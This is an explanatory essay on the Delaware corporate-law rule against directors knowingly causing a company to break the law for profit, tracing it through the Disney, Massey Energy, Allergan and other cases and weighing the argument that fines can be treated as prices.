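# Corporate law's rule against seeking profit by breaking the law, and whether it reaches conduct that is lawful but gravely dangerous

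## What directors owe, and how a court can hold them to it

American corporate law gives directors wide freedom to decide how a company should make money, but one limit is strict. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors breach their duty to the company if they knowingly cause it to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Lawyers have several names for this limit, and the plainest description is the rule against knowing illegality.

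### Companies, directors and Delaware

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and the people who run it. It can own property, sign contracts and sue. Its owners, the shareholders, put up money in return for shares. They can lose that money, but under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* they are ordinarily not liable for the company's debts.

Shareholders elect a board of directors, and section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the company's affairs under the board's management or direction. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the business day to day. One person can be a shareholder, director and officer at once. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has been Facebook's controlling shareholder, board chairman and chief executive at the same time.

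Directors and officers control other people's money, so they owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit, in this case that of the company and its shareholders.

A business can incorporate in any US state, wherever its offices are, and courts elsewhere generally apply that state's law to disputes among the company, its directors and its shareholders. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of the US companies that first sold shares to the public in 2025 chose Delaware. Their disputes go to the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges decide cases without juries and have written most of modern American corporate case law. Appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

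### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors and officers owe two duties. One, the duty of care, requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to act prudently. Judges look at how long the directors spent on a decision, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. *The Delaware Way*, a guide the state publishes, describes the standard as gross negligence, meaning that courts step in only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person in their position would do.

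The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. A director who sells the company a building at an inflated price breaches this duty, even if the board reviewed the purchase carefully.

Courts apply both duties through the business judgment rule. They presume that directors decided in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. While that presumption holds, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The reason is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and few directors would if every failed venture led to a trial about their judgment.

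Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing gross negligence, bad faith, or a conflict of interest affecting most of the board. If there is a conflict, the directors generally have to prove that the deal was fair to the company. Section 144 of the statute gives them alternatives to proving fairness, chiefly approval by informed directors or shareholders who have no stake in the deal. The legislature widened those protections in March 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) recounts that many observers saw the changes as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026.

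### Exculpation clauses

Before 1985, courts almost never held directors liable for carelessness alone. That year, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable in damages for gross negligence. *Meaningful Good Faith* (Kostant 2011) describes how the legislature soon undid the ruling's effect by adding section 102(b)(7), which lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter (the founding document it files with the state). The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most companies adopted one.

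For the rule against knowing illegality, the exceptions matter more than the protection. No clause can protect a director from liability for a breach of the duty of loyalty, an act "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, "a knowing violation of law", a deal from which the director drew an improper personal benefit, or the unlawful payment of dividends. A later amendment extended the section to officers, but they remain liable for carelessness when the claim belongs to the company.

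An exculpation clause also covers only money damages, so a court can still order directors to stop. In 2026 the Court of Chancery barred the internet company Cloudflare from carrying out a plan to preserve its founders' voting control. The court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove that the committee reviewing the plan had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) reports that the judge then sent his ruling to the state's Supreme Court for review.

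### Good faith and positive law

Much therefore depends on what counts as bad faith. The leading answer comes from a 2006 Delaware Supreme Court decision in a dispute over pay. The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, and he left after about a year with roughly $140 million. Shareholders sued the directors and lost, but the court used the case to explain bad faith, a concept it thought judges had left underdeveloped.

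Acting with actual intent to do harm is clearly bad faith. Gross negligence alone is not, because section 102(b)(7) allows companies to excuse carelessness but not bad faith, and treating the two as one would have eliminated that protection. The court placed "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities" between intent to harm and gross negligence, and held that it is also bad faith. A company can neither excuse it in the charter nor reimburse the director for the resulting liability.

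Delaware judges for a time described good faith as a third duty beside care and loyalty. In 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court placed it inside the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter*. A director can therefore breach the duty of loyalty by acting in bad faith, even without gaining financially.

The Disney court's examples of bad faith include acting with "the intent to violate applicable positive law", as the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson (2006) reports. Positive law is law in force, such as statutes, regulations and binding orders. It does not include ethics, voluntary standards or good industry practice. If a permit caps what a factory may discharge into a river, the cap is positive law, but a trade association's advice to discharge half as much is not, even if every expert agrees with it.

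The rule also has a basis in the statute. Section 101(b) allows people to form a corporation only for "lawful business or purposes". Section 102(a)(3) lets the founders state its purpose in the charter as "any lawful act or activity", and charters typically use similar wording. Directors who have the company break the law therefore take it outside the purposes for which the state allowed it to exist. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, stresses that directors cannot meet their obligation to keep the company within the law by showing that they were trying to maximise its earnings.

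Commentators disagree about how old the rule is. Nobody had seriously accused Disney's directors of lawbreaking, so the court did not need its remark about positive law to decide the case. Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, and several co-authors argued that the duty to obey the law had always been part of Delaware law. Kostant objects that they cite no cases for this, and that all the decisions clearly enforcing the duty came after Disney. On either account, the duty binds directors today.

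### One bad contract, treated three ways

Suppose a chemical company's board signs a ten-year contract with a waste contractor, and the contract ends up costing the company $40 million. If the directors studied the contractor, took advice and simply misjudged it, the business judgment rule protects them.

Now suppose the directors were careless and approved the contract in ten minutes, without reading it or asking who the contractor was. A court could find that they were grossly negligent and breached their duty of care, but if the charter has an exculpation clause, they would still pay no damages.

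Suppose instead that most of the directors secretly own the contractor. They have breached their duty of loyalty unless they can prove that the terms were fair to the company. The exculpation clause does not protect them.

In the last version, the directors own no part of the contractor and have read the whole contract. They know the contractor will dump the waste in a river, in breach of its permit, and they choose it because dumping is cheap. They have acted in bad faith, and therefore disloyally, so the exculpation clause does not apply. The fairness of the price is irrelevant. They breached their duty when they signed, even if the dumping would have saved the company millions. But damages compensate for a loss, so a suit for money usually comes after fines and clean-up costs have exceeded the saving.

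### The derivative suit

When directors harm the company, the claim belongs to the company. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, Inc.* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that whether a claim belongs to the company or its shareholders depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive any recovery. In the chemical company's case, the company suffered the harm and would receive the recovery. Its shareholders lost only because their shares are worth less.

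The board decides whether the company sues, which creates a conflict of interest when the claim is against the directors themselves. A derivative suit addresses this by letting a shareholder bring the company's claim on its behalf. The shareholder must generally have owned shares when the wrong took place and must keep them while the case runs.

Before suing, the shareholder must either ask the board to bring the claim itself, which lawyers call making a demand, or explain why asking would be futile. Most choose to explain, because making a demand concedes that the board is fit to consider it, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal.

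The current test for futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). For each director, the court asks whether that director received a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability. If the answer is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder need not ask the board to sue.

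That case shows how hard this is. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to its shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it then paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A union pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover money for the company, without first making a demand on the board.

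The board had nine members, so the fund had to show that five could not judge the matter fairly. Facebook did not contest this for three of them. For two more, the fund pointed to friendships, business dealings and a shared belief that founders should keep control of their companies, but the court found these ties too weak. The fund also could not rely on its charge that the directors had been careless. Facebook's charter had an exculpation clause, so the directors could not lose money over that claim and had no personal reason to block it. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the directors had done wrong.

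An exculpation clause thus protects careless directors from damages and prevents a shareholder from using a charge of carelessness to sue on the company's behalf without the board's consent. A credible charge that at least half of the directors knowingly broke the law can expose them to damages and let the shareholder sue, which is why shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy could frame their case around it. So can a credible charge that they breached their oversight duty, which requires a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems.

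The complaint itself must make the charge credible. Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery requires it to state "with particularity" the reasons for not making a demand. In a 2020 case that JD Supra describes, the court read those words by reference to the rule for pleading fraud, under which a general accusation is not enough. The shareholder needs names, dates and documents before winning any power to question witnesses. Delaware's judges have for years urged shareholders to use their separate right to inspect company records first, as the Court of Chancery did in an earlier round of the Disney case. Recent legislation has reduced what companies must hand over but preserves access to core documents.

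The company usually responds by asking the court to dismiss the suit. At that point the judge assumes that the specific facts alleged in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. Many of the best-known rulings on directors' duties come from this stage. A ruling for the shareholder lets the case continue but does not decide what the directors actually did.

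Any money from a judgment or settlement in the suit goes to the company. The shareholder who sued gains only through the value of the shares, and the lawyers collect a fee. People downriver from the chemical company get nothing from a derivative suit and cannot bring one unless they own shares. They have to sue the company for their own injuries or rely on a regulator.

### Legal risk and business risk

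As Pollman reads the cases, Delaware courts give directors broad latitude over business risk (the risk that a lawful choice turns out badly) but not over legal risk. On her reading, directors may let a bank take enormous gambles but may not let a start-up knowingly break the law. She points out that either activity might benefit or harm society, and that corporate law does not try to determine which.

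If no statute, permit or order covered the chemical company's waste, the cheap contract would be lawful, even if the company's own engineers had told the board that a leak could kill thousands of people. Developers of the most capable AI models may face similar choices, because no specific law forbids much of the dangerous activity open to them. Does the rule against knowingly breaking the law for profit, or any other duty directors owe, bar them from seeking a lawful profit that puts many lives at risk?

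## Massey Energy: knowingly breaking safety law for profit

On 5 April 2010 an explosion in the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest American mining accident in 40 years. Massey Energy, the country's sixth-largest coal producer, owned the mine. Within weeks, Massey's shareholders brought derivative suits accusing its directors and officers of letting the company ignore safety law.

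Strine (2011) explained in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* why directors may not break the law for profit, and lawyers now call an accusation that directors did so a Massey claim. Massey's conduct was both illegal and deadly, but Strine's explanation depends only on the illegality.

### "Run coal"

Don Blankenship was Massey's chief executive from November 2000 until December 2010. In that time the company's workforce more than doubled, to over 7,000, and its market value rose from $758 million to about $3.5 billion. He fought constantly with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, and said openly that he knew better than its officials how to keep miners safe.

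In October 2005 Blankenship sent a memo telling the superintendents of Massey's underground mines to ignore any request to do anything other than "run coal", such as building overcasts, because coal "pays the bills". Overcasts are part of a mine's ventilation, which keeps explosive methane from building up. Days later he sent a second memo denying that he put profits ahead of safety. Strine thought Massey's staff could reasonably conclude that Blankenship did put profits first, and that anyone who wanted to get ahead should not question it.

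A fire at Massey's Aracoma mine killed two miners in 2006. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to ten criminal charges, including making a false statement and a wilful safety violation resulting in death, and agreed to pay about $4.5 million. That year it also paid $20 million to settle a federal claim that it had breached its water-pollution permits some 4,500 times. A jury had already awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector who said the company had fired him for reporting hazards to the government.

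Shareholders had already sued the directors over safety in 2007. To settle that suit, the board created a safety and environmental committee, which had to report to the board every quarter on the company's compliance with mine safety law. But federal citations against Massey rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653. At Upper Big Branch alone, inspectors issued 48 orders in 2009 withdrawing miners over repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate.

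Investigators appointed by West Virginia's governor concluded that a small methane ignition became a massive explosion because basic protections had failed. The ventilation did not clear the gas, and the water sprays on the mining machines did not work. Massey had also spread too little rock dust, the crushed limestone that keeps coal dust from catching fire. Of 1,803 dust samples federal officials took afterwards, almost 79% fell short of the legal standard. Federal investigators found that Massey had recorded hazards at the mine in one set of books and left them out of the set it showed to inspectors.

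### The accusation against the board

The shareholders accused Blankenship and his managers of choosing to break safety law to produce more coal at lower cost. They accused the independent directors, who had no management role, of knowing that the company was breaking the law and doing nothing that would stop it. These directors had seen the guilty plea, the settlements and the rising citations, and had left Blankenship in charge. The shareholders said the new committee and its reports were not a serious effort to make the company obey the law.

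In response, the directors pointed out that Massey's rate of violations per inspection day was close to the industry average, slightly above it in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009. They attributed the rising totals to stricter enforcement across the industry. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, shared Blankenship's belief that the agency favoured the miners' union and was singling out Massey's non-union mines.

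Strine wrote that these points would deserve careful consideration at a trial, where each director's state of mind would be a crucial issue, but he gave them little weight in deciding whether the complaint could go forward. Massey had already admitted to crimes, and in his view the directors of a repeat offender cannot rely on signs of effort when specific facts suggest they knew the violations were continuing and that managers wanted to fight the regulator and hide evidence from it.

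The independent directors are accused of failing to act, so the claim against them falls under the oversight duty, and Strine analysed the whole suit under that duty. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira 2024) distinguishes directors who let others break the law through poor oversight from directors who cause the lawbreaking themselves by approving a plan to profit from it. Courts and lawyers often treat the two claims together for convenience, and in practice the claims can be hard to tell apart.

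### Why lawbreaking counts as disloyalty

Strine based his argument on the fact that Delaware law lets people form a corporation only for lawful business. As he put it, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A company may seek profit in almost any way, provided that both the business and the means are lawful. A director's job is to serve the company within the limits the state has put on it, so a director who knowingly has it seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, however large the profit.

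In a 2007 case, *Desimone v. Barrows*, he had written that directors have no authority to turn the company into a "rogue" and so expose it to penalties (quoted in Uebler 2008, *Shareholder Police Power*). On this view, directors lack the power to choose lawbreaking, so a court has no business judgment to respect. They can lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes they must try in good faith to have the company comply.

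This reasoning would hold even without the 29 deaths, and it applies to Massey's breaches of its water permits as fully as to the missing rock dust. If no law had required ventilation or rock dusting, the same decisions could have killed the same miners, but the shareholders would have had no claim of this kind.

The gravity of the harm still affects which cases succeed, but it helps only a claim that already rests on a broken law. Shapira finds that courts are more willing to impose liability as the violations become more serious, and that in the few decisions letting such claims proceed, courts expressly mention the consequences. Shareholders' lawyers rarely pursue minor violations because they must spend heavily on investigation before they file.

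### Earlier rulings

A New York court had applied a similar rule much earlier, in *Roth v. Robertson* (1909). The manager of an amusement park had used company money to pay people to keep quiet after they threatened to complain about the park's illegal Sunday opening. The court made him repay the money, even though he had spent it for the company's benefit.

Seitz (1974) relied on that case in *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, a federal appeal governed by New York law. The Democratic National Committee owed AT&T about $1.5 million for communications services at its 1968 convention, and AT&T had not collected the debt. Shareholders brought a derivative suit, which the trial judge dismissed because directors ordinarily decide whether to pursue a debtor.

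Seitz agreed that the business judgment rule would protect a simple decision not to collect the debt. But the shareholders also said that AT&T had in effect given the party the money, which would have been an illegal campaign contribution. The rule does not protect illegal acts, so he sent the case back. To win, the shareholders would have to prove that AT&T had made a gift in connection with a federal election and had meant to influence the result. The claim would fail if the directors had legitimate business reasons for not collecting the debt.

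The law on campaign contributions was meant partly to protect shareholders by preventing managers from spending the company's money on politics without their consent, and Seitz gave weight to that purpose in *Miller*. Mine safety law has no such purpose, and Strine wrote that it exists to protect miners. The rule he stated in *Massey* is therefore broader than the decision in *Miller* required, because it covers laws that aren't meant to protect shareholders at all.

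The Delaware cases he cited were more recent. In *Guttman v. Huang* (2003), the Court of Chancery said that a director cannot act loyally while causing the company to violate the positive laws that bind it. Uebler observes that the court offered no further analysis. *Metro Communication* (2004) dealt with bribes that a company had allegedly paid to obtain government permits. The court held that directors who took part in such bribery would breach their duty of loyalty, even if they believed it would be profitable. That ruling counts against Kostant's view that every decision clearly enforcing the duty came after *Disney*.

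Strine had written both of those opinions, so in Massey he was largely building on his own work. The Delaware Supreme Court gave the idea wider authority by endorsing it, though only in passing, in the Disney case.

### Objections to the charter argument

The corporate law scholar Melvin Eisenberg argued in 2006 that a director can act loyally towards a company while consciously causing it to break the law. The argument has some force, because if loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, a director who makes the company richer and gains nothing personally does not look disloyal, however wrong the conduct. Strine called this a straw man and replied that Eisenberg had ignored the terms on which Delaware grants charters.

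Uebler records that Eisenberg wrote in 1990 that directors owe a duty to act lawfully, alongside their duties of care and loyalty. Eisenberg and Strine agreed that directors must obey the law but disagreed about which duty they breach when they don't. The disagreement matters little for damages, because section 102(b)(7) does not allow exculpation for a knowing violation of law, whichever duty it breaches.

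Stephen Bainbridge, another corporate law scholar, doubted that corporate law should make directors liable just because they decided that breaking a particular statute served the company's interests. Uebler takes a position between Bainbridge's and Strine's. He would have courts presume bad faith when directors knowingly break the law, but let the directors rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that they reasonably relied on a lawyer's opinion. He would not let them rebut it by showing that they meant well by the company or made it money. He notes that section 102(b)(7) lists acts "not in good faith" and knowing violations of law separately, so the legislature may not have considered them the same.

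*What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*, a blog post by the law firm Allen Matkins, disputes the premise that Delaware does not charter lawbreakers. It notes that Delaware corporations sell cannabis, which is illegal under federal law, and argues that Strine cannot have meant only Delaware's laws because Massey had broken federal ones. The post adds that so many laws and regulations now apply to large companies that most cannot comply with all of them.

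The last point is the easiest to answer because the duty is to try in good faith to comply. Directors don't breach it just because their company slips up somewhere in thousands of pages of regulation. Cannabis is harder because the violation is deliberate and is the whole business. If Strine's argument holds without exceptions, the directors of a Delaware cannabis company breach their duty every day. They probably have little to fear from a derivative suit while federal prosecutors leave the company alone, since it has lost nothing that a shareholder could recover. But the lack of a recoverable loss doesn't explain how their conduct is loyal.

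Shapira partly answers the post's other question, how directors are to know which violations count. Delaware courts treat violations of civil regulations and criminal statutes alike. Some scholars and other states' laws would excuse some or all non-criminal violations, and some economists defend profitable ones. A deliberate breach of contract probably does not count, because Delaware law allows a company to break a contract and pay compensation. Breaking stock exchange rules does not count either. It is unsettled whether the rule covers foreign laws.

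The rule seems to cover torts, the civil wrongs for which injured people can sue. Fox News broadcast false claims that Dominion's voting machines had helped to rig the 2020 presidential election, and Fox paid $787.5 million to settle Dominion's defamation suit. Fox's shareholders then sued its directors and officers. In 2023 the Court of Chancery chose a group of shareholders to lead the case, partly because their complaint included a Massey claim that looked promising. Shapira reads the decision as implying that a business model built on knowingly committing a tort can breach the duty of loyalty. The decision is weak authority, because the court was only choosing who would run the litigation. But if Shapira is right, the rule could reach conduct that no statute forbids, when directors know that it wrongs someone in a way the courts already recognise.

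### What the courts decided

Neither Massey opinion held any director or officer liable. In January 2011 Massey agreed to merge with Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better safety record. After the merger, the claims against Massey's directors would belong to Alpha. The shareholders asked the court to stop the deal because the board had not put the claims into a trust for the shareholders' benefit or tried to value them.

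Strine refused on 31 May 2011. He had "little doubt" that the claims would survive a motion to dismiss, but he did not think they were worth much compared with an $8.5 billion merger. The shareholders' expert had estimated that the alleged breaches caused losses of $900 million to $1.4 billion. This was what the disaster had cost Massey, and the company could recover it only by proving that individual directors had knowingly failed in their duty. Massey had $95 million of liability insurance for its directors and officers, and such policies usually exclude deliberate crimes. Proving knowledge would therefore expose the directors to damages that the insurance probably would not cover.

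He was also unsure what a trial would show about Blankenship. A man who wanted profit from the mine had no reason to destroy it, and being willing to break safety rules is different from knowingly putting the whole mine at risk. He declined to guess how likely a court was to find that Blankenship had caused the explosion by knowingly encouraging lawbreaking.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011) reports that the shareholders approved the merger the next day. The derivative suit then stalled for years, first because prosecutors asked for a delay and then because Alpha went bankrupt.

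Bouchard dismissed the case in 2017, in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. By then the complaint accused fourteen former directors and officers of running a deliberate plan to disregard safety regulations. Bouchard found that it would clearly have stated a valid claim if the merger had not happened. But the shareholders had exchanged their Massey shares for Alpha shares and cash, and so had lost the right to bring Massey's claim. Neither exception applied, because the merger was not carried out merely to get rid of the suit and was not a simple reorganisation. The shareholders also tried to present the claim as their own, but the harm they described was to the company.

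Bouchard thought the result was fair, since Alpha had paid for everything Massey owned, including the claim, and had taken on Massey's debts to others. He left Alpha free to sue. The debts Alpha took on were large. In December 2011 it had agreed with federal prosecutors to spend at least $80 million on safety at Massey's former mines, put $48 million into research on miners' health and safety, and pay $46.5 million to the families of the dead and to two injured miners. It also paid $265 million to settle a separate suit by investors who accused Massey of securities fraud.

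Blankenship had retired at the end of 2010 with roughly $12 million in severance. In December 2015 a federal jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the other charges. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and his appeals failed. The jury therefore found that he had deliberately set out to break safety law, but Massey's shareholders recovered nothing from the criminal case.

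### What the company loses when lawbreaking pays

Massey had plainly lost money by the time its shareholders sued. The case is harder when the lawbreaking is profitable. Suppose a chemical company's directors knowingly hired a contractor to dump its waste in a river, which saved the company $60 million but later cost it $50 million in fines and clean-up. The directors breached their duty, yet the company is $10 million better off.

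Uebler considers several ways to set the damages. A court could award a token sum for the breach itself. It could make the directors pay the full $50 million. Or it could apply the net loss rule, which subtracts the gains from the losses, and in this example the directors would pay nothing. He prefers the net loss rule because without it the shareholders would keep the benefit of the $60 million gain and also collect $50 million from the directors who earned it. He adds that prosecutors could still punish the directors. *Miller* gives him some support, because Seitz noted that New York law apparently required a loss to the company as well as a broken statute. AT&T's shareholders could point to the uncollected $1.5 million as that loss.

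Shapira calls the net loss rule outdated and bad policy. It excuses directors who acted in bad faith because their plan worked, and it removes lawyers' incentive to sue. He points to other ways to deal with the windfall, such as the legal scholar Cynthia Williams's proposal to put the money into a fund for people injured by the lawbreaking. Victims would then gain something from a derivative suit.

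The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, has proposed keeping the net loss rule with restrictions. Directors would have to prove the gains, and a court could refuse to count gains where doing so would offend public policy. Directors also could not use the profits from one violation to offset the losses from a separate but identical one. Under that restriction, Massey's directors could arguably not have used savings on ventilation at its other mines to offset the losses from the explosion at Upper Big Branch.

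Offsetting the savings against the losses would hardly have helped the directors anyway. Investigators thought a mine of that size could justify a two-man rock-dusting crew on at least two shifts a day. Massey had one such crew for the whole mine, working part-time with faulty equipment. Whatever it saved in wages, by 2011 it had recorded a $166.6 million charge for the disaster. Strine thought that directors who had knowingly caused the explosion might owe hundreds of millions of dollars for fines, settlements and lost mining profits. He doubted that they should have to pay for the fall in Massey's share price caused by investors' low opinion of its managers, since incompetence alone does not make directors liable.

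The net loss rule matters most when a company can avoid paying for the harm it causes others. Massey had to pay for much of the harm it caused because regulators, prosecutors and the miners' families could all pursue it. If none of them had been able to, Massey might have made a profit, and under the net loss rule its directors would have owed it no damages. The courts have not yet settled the question. Shapira reported in early 2025 that no case of this kind had gone to trial, so no judge had needed to calculate damages.

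### When the law is in dispute

The rule covers only directors who know that they are breaking the law. Directors seldom record a decision to break the law, so judges infer one from what the company did. Shapira finds that judges consider how openly the company defied the law, how much of its business involved violations, and what conduct it rewarded with pay or promotions. A hundred violations in 400 transactions are stronger evidence of a plan than a thousand in a million. In a suit over Walmart's sales of opioid painkillers, the court allowed the claims to proceed partly because Walmart had given large bonuses to pharmacists who attracted opioid customers.

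It is harder to show that a company knowingly broke the law when the law is unclear or the company thinks its regulator has misread it. Companies may lawfully contest alleged violations, and Massey appealed 34% of its own in 2009, compared with 27% across the industry. Strine nevertheless counted Massey's habit of arguing with the law against it, because the company had a criminal record and serious violations were continuing in its mines. A mine operator can obey a rule while contesting it, for example by repairing the ventilation and disputing the fine. If it leaves the ventilation unrepaired during the appeal, it risks its miners' lives should its objection prove wrong.

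The 2024 TransUnion decision protects directors whose company has a real disagreement with its regulator. TransUnion, which sells credit reports and scores, accepted a binding order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017 over its marketing. The bureau later sued, alleging that the company had violated the order, and shareholders accused the directors of choosing to violate it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit because the company's records suggested that the board had monitored the company's efforts to comply and had taken advice. The bureau's accusation did not show that the directors believed they were breaking the order.

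Allergan's directors fared worse at first. Doctors may prescribe the company's drug Botox for uses that the federal drug regulator has not approved, but Allergan could not lawfully promote it for those uses. In 2010 it agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay $600 million over such promotion. Shareholders pointed to board-approved plans that relied on sales for unapproved uses. In *Louisiana Municipal Police Employees' Retirement System v. Pyott* (2012), the Court of Chancery found it reasonable to infer that the directors had knowingly approved a business plan that depended on illegal marketing. At that stage the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, even though the directors might have believed that the company could win those sales lawfully, since the line between informing doctors and promoting a drug is not always clear.

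The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2013. It held that the Court of Chancery should have considered itself bound by a California federal court's earlier dismissal of a similar suit by other Allergan shareholders. The Supreme Court did not reject the ruling's account of what directors owe.

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. Uebler would extend that protection to directors who reasonably rely on a lawyer's opinion that an act's illegality is reasonably disputed. Shapira infers from the Walmart case that directors will probably be fully protected if they were advised that the company is complying, but probably not if they were advised that it is violating the law and the penalty is likely to be small. He expects directors to start asking their lawyers to confirm compliance, and shareholders to challenge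 those confirmations.

A good deal of ordinary business falls between those two kinds of advice. Large companies often act while knowing that a regulator may disagree with them, and Shapira separates this from a premeditated decision to violate a clear requirement. That qualifies Pollman's contrast between business risk and legal risk. Directors have some room to take legal risks when they are unsure what the law requires, but not when they are unsure only whether anyone will enforce it. Suppose a lawyer tells the chemical company's board that the limits in its permit probably do not apply to a new kind of waste. If the directors honestly accept that advice and discharge the waste, they have taken a legal risk, but they have not acted in bad faith, even if a court later disagrees. If the lawyer says that the limits do apply but that inspectors visit only once a year, directors who go ahead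 are knowingly breaking the law.

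## The proposal to treat fines as prices

Some scholars would defend the directors who know that the permit applies and dump the waste anyway because inspectors seldom visit. Easterbrook and Fischel, who apply economics to law, claimed in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982) that managers have no general obligation to avoid violating regulatory laws when the violations are profitable. Penalties, they wrote, are "a measure of how much firms should spend to achieve compliance". If so, a fine is a price, and directors may pay it whenever the act is worth more to the company than the fine.

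The claim appears in a footnote to Easterbrook and Fischel's article about companies that fight off a takeover by suing the bidder under antitrust law. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) quotes the footnote to rebut it. Easterbrook and Fischel argued that managers who bring such suits are defending their own positions, and that managers may not pursue their own idea of the public interest at investors' expense. The footnote is consistent with that view, because a manager who turns down a profitable violation also gives up investors' money for the public's benefit. Bainbridge and several co-authors have since suggested that the business judgment rule should protect a board that weighs the costs and benefits of complying with the law.

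The reasoning comes from the economics of pollution taxes. If a factory pays a tax on each tonne of pollution equal to the harm that tonne does, it will pollute only when the benefit to it is greater than the harm. The government then does not need to forbid the pollution. Economists call such a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it.

A fine works like a price only if it equals the harm to outsiders, increased to account for violations that nobody detects. A company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught must therefore pay ten times the harm when it is caught. The company's gain must also be a real gain to society, such as saved labour or materials, rather than money taken from someone else.

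### A violation that pays

Suppose a chemical company would have to spend $8 million to obey a safety rule. The fine for breaking the rule is $40 million and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected fine is $4 million, and the company can expect to save $4 million by violating the rule. But the violation also causes $30 million of expected harm to the plant's neighbours. After subtracting the $8 million saved on compliance, society has a net expected loss of $22 million. The fine doesn't affect this total because it only moves money from the company to the government.

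The economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on punishment suggests correcting this by setting the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which here comes to $300 million. The company would then expect to pay $30 million if it broke the law and $8 million if it complied, so it would comply.

If the expected harm were only $5 million, complying would still cost $8 million, so society would be $3 million better off if the company violated the rule. The corrected fine would be $50 million, but the company would expect to pay only $5 million and would still violate. On Easterbrook and Fischel's reasoning it should, because the rule is too strict for this plant.

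With the original $40 million fine, however, the directors see the same $4 million gain from breaking the law whether the neighbours lose $5 million or $30 million. Unless legislators have matched the fine to the harm, the fine's size does not help directors tell a useful violation from a disastrous one.

### What real penalties measure

Legislators mostly have not matched fines to the harm caused, and Bubb and Cohen show that penalties depend on other things. Under the Clean Water Act, civil penalties accrue by the day and vary with the type and length of the violation, not with the damage downstream. The federal law against bribing foreign officials sets flat maximum fines, with an alternative maximum based on the money gained or lost. Federal sentencing guidelines multiply a company's base fine by a score that reflects senior managers' involvement, past misconduct and the quality of the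 compliance programme, although a spill does the same damage to a river whether or not managers knew about it.

Enforcers often weaken the link further by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) finds that, where deterrence is already weak, such discounts can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. In the example, a 50% discount would cut the expected fine from $4 million to $2 million and leave the neighbours' losses unchanged.

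The company's gain can also be a poor measure of the benefit to society. Saving $8 million on safety equipment frees resources for other uses, but much profitable lawbreaking only transfers money. A bribe may take a contract from a competitor who would have done the work better or more cheaply, and a price-fixing cartel profits by overcharging its customers. Directors who compare gains with fines count all of this money as a reason to break the law.

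Some companies also could not pay a fine large enough to match the harm. A company with $60 million in assets can lose no more than $60 million, however large the fine, so at a 10% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $6 million, which is less than the $8 million cost of compliance. The problem grows with the danger, because an accident that killed thousands of people could do far more harm than the company responsible was worth.

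### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) explains why penalties match harm so poorly. It defines a price as "money extracted for doing what is permitted" and a sanction as a "detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden". A tax on each tonne of pollution is a price, and the factory is supposed to work out how much pollution is worth paying for. The fine for running a red light is a sanction, and a driver is supposed to stop, even when late for something worth more than the fine. A price usually rises gradually as the conduct increases, while a sanction jumps as soon as someone breaks the rule.

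Cooter argued that officials should charge a price for conduct when they can measure its harm more reliably than they can specify the right behaviour, and should forbid departures from the right behaviour when the reverse is true. A fine for breaking such a rule needs only to be large enough to deter.

In the example, any fine above $80 million would make the company comply, because a 10% chance of paying it would cost more than $8 million on average. Legislators could set such a fine knowing only that the expected harm was well above $8 million, without knowing whether it was $30 million or $130 million.

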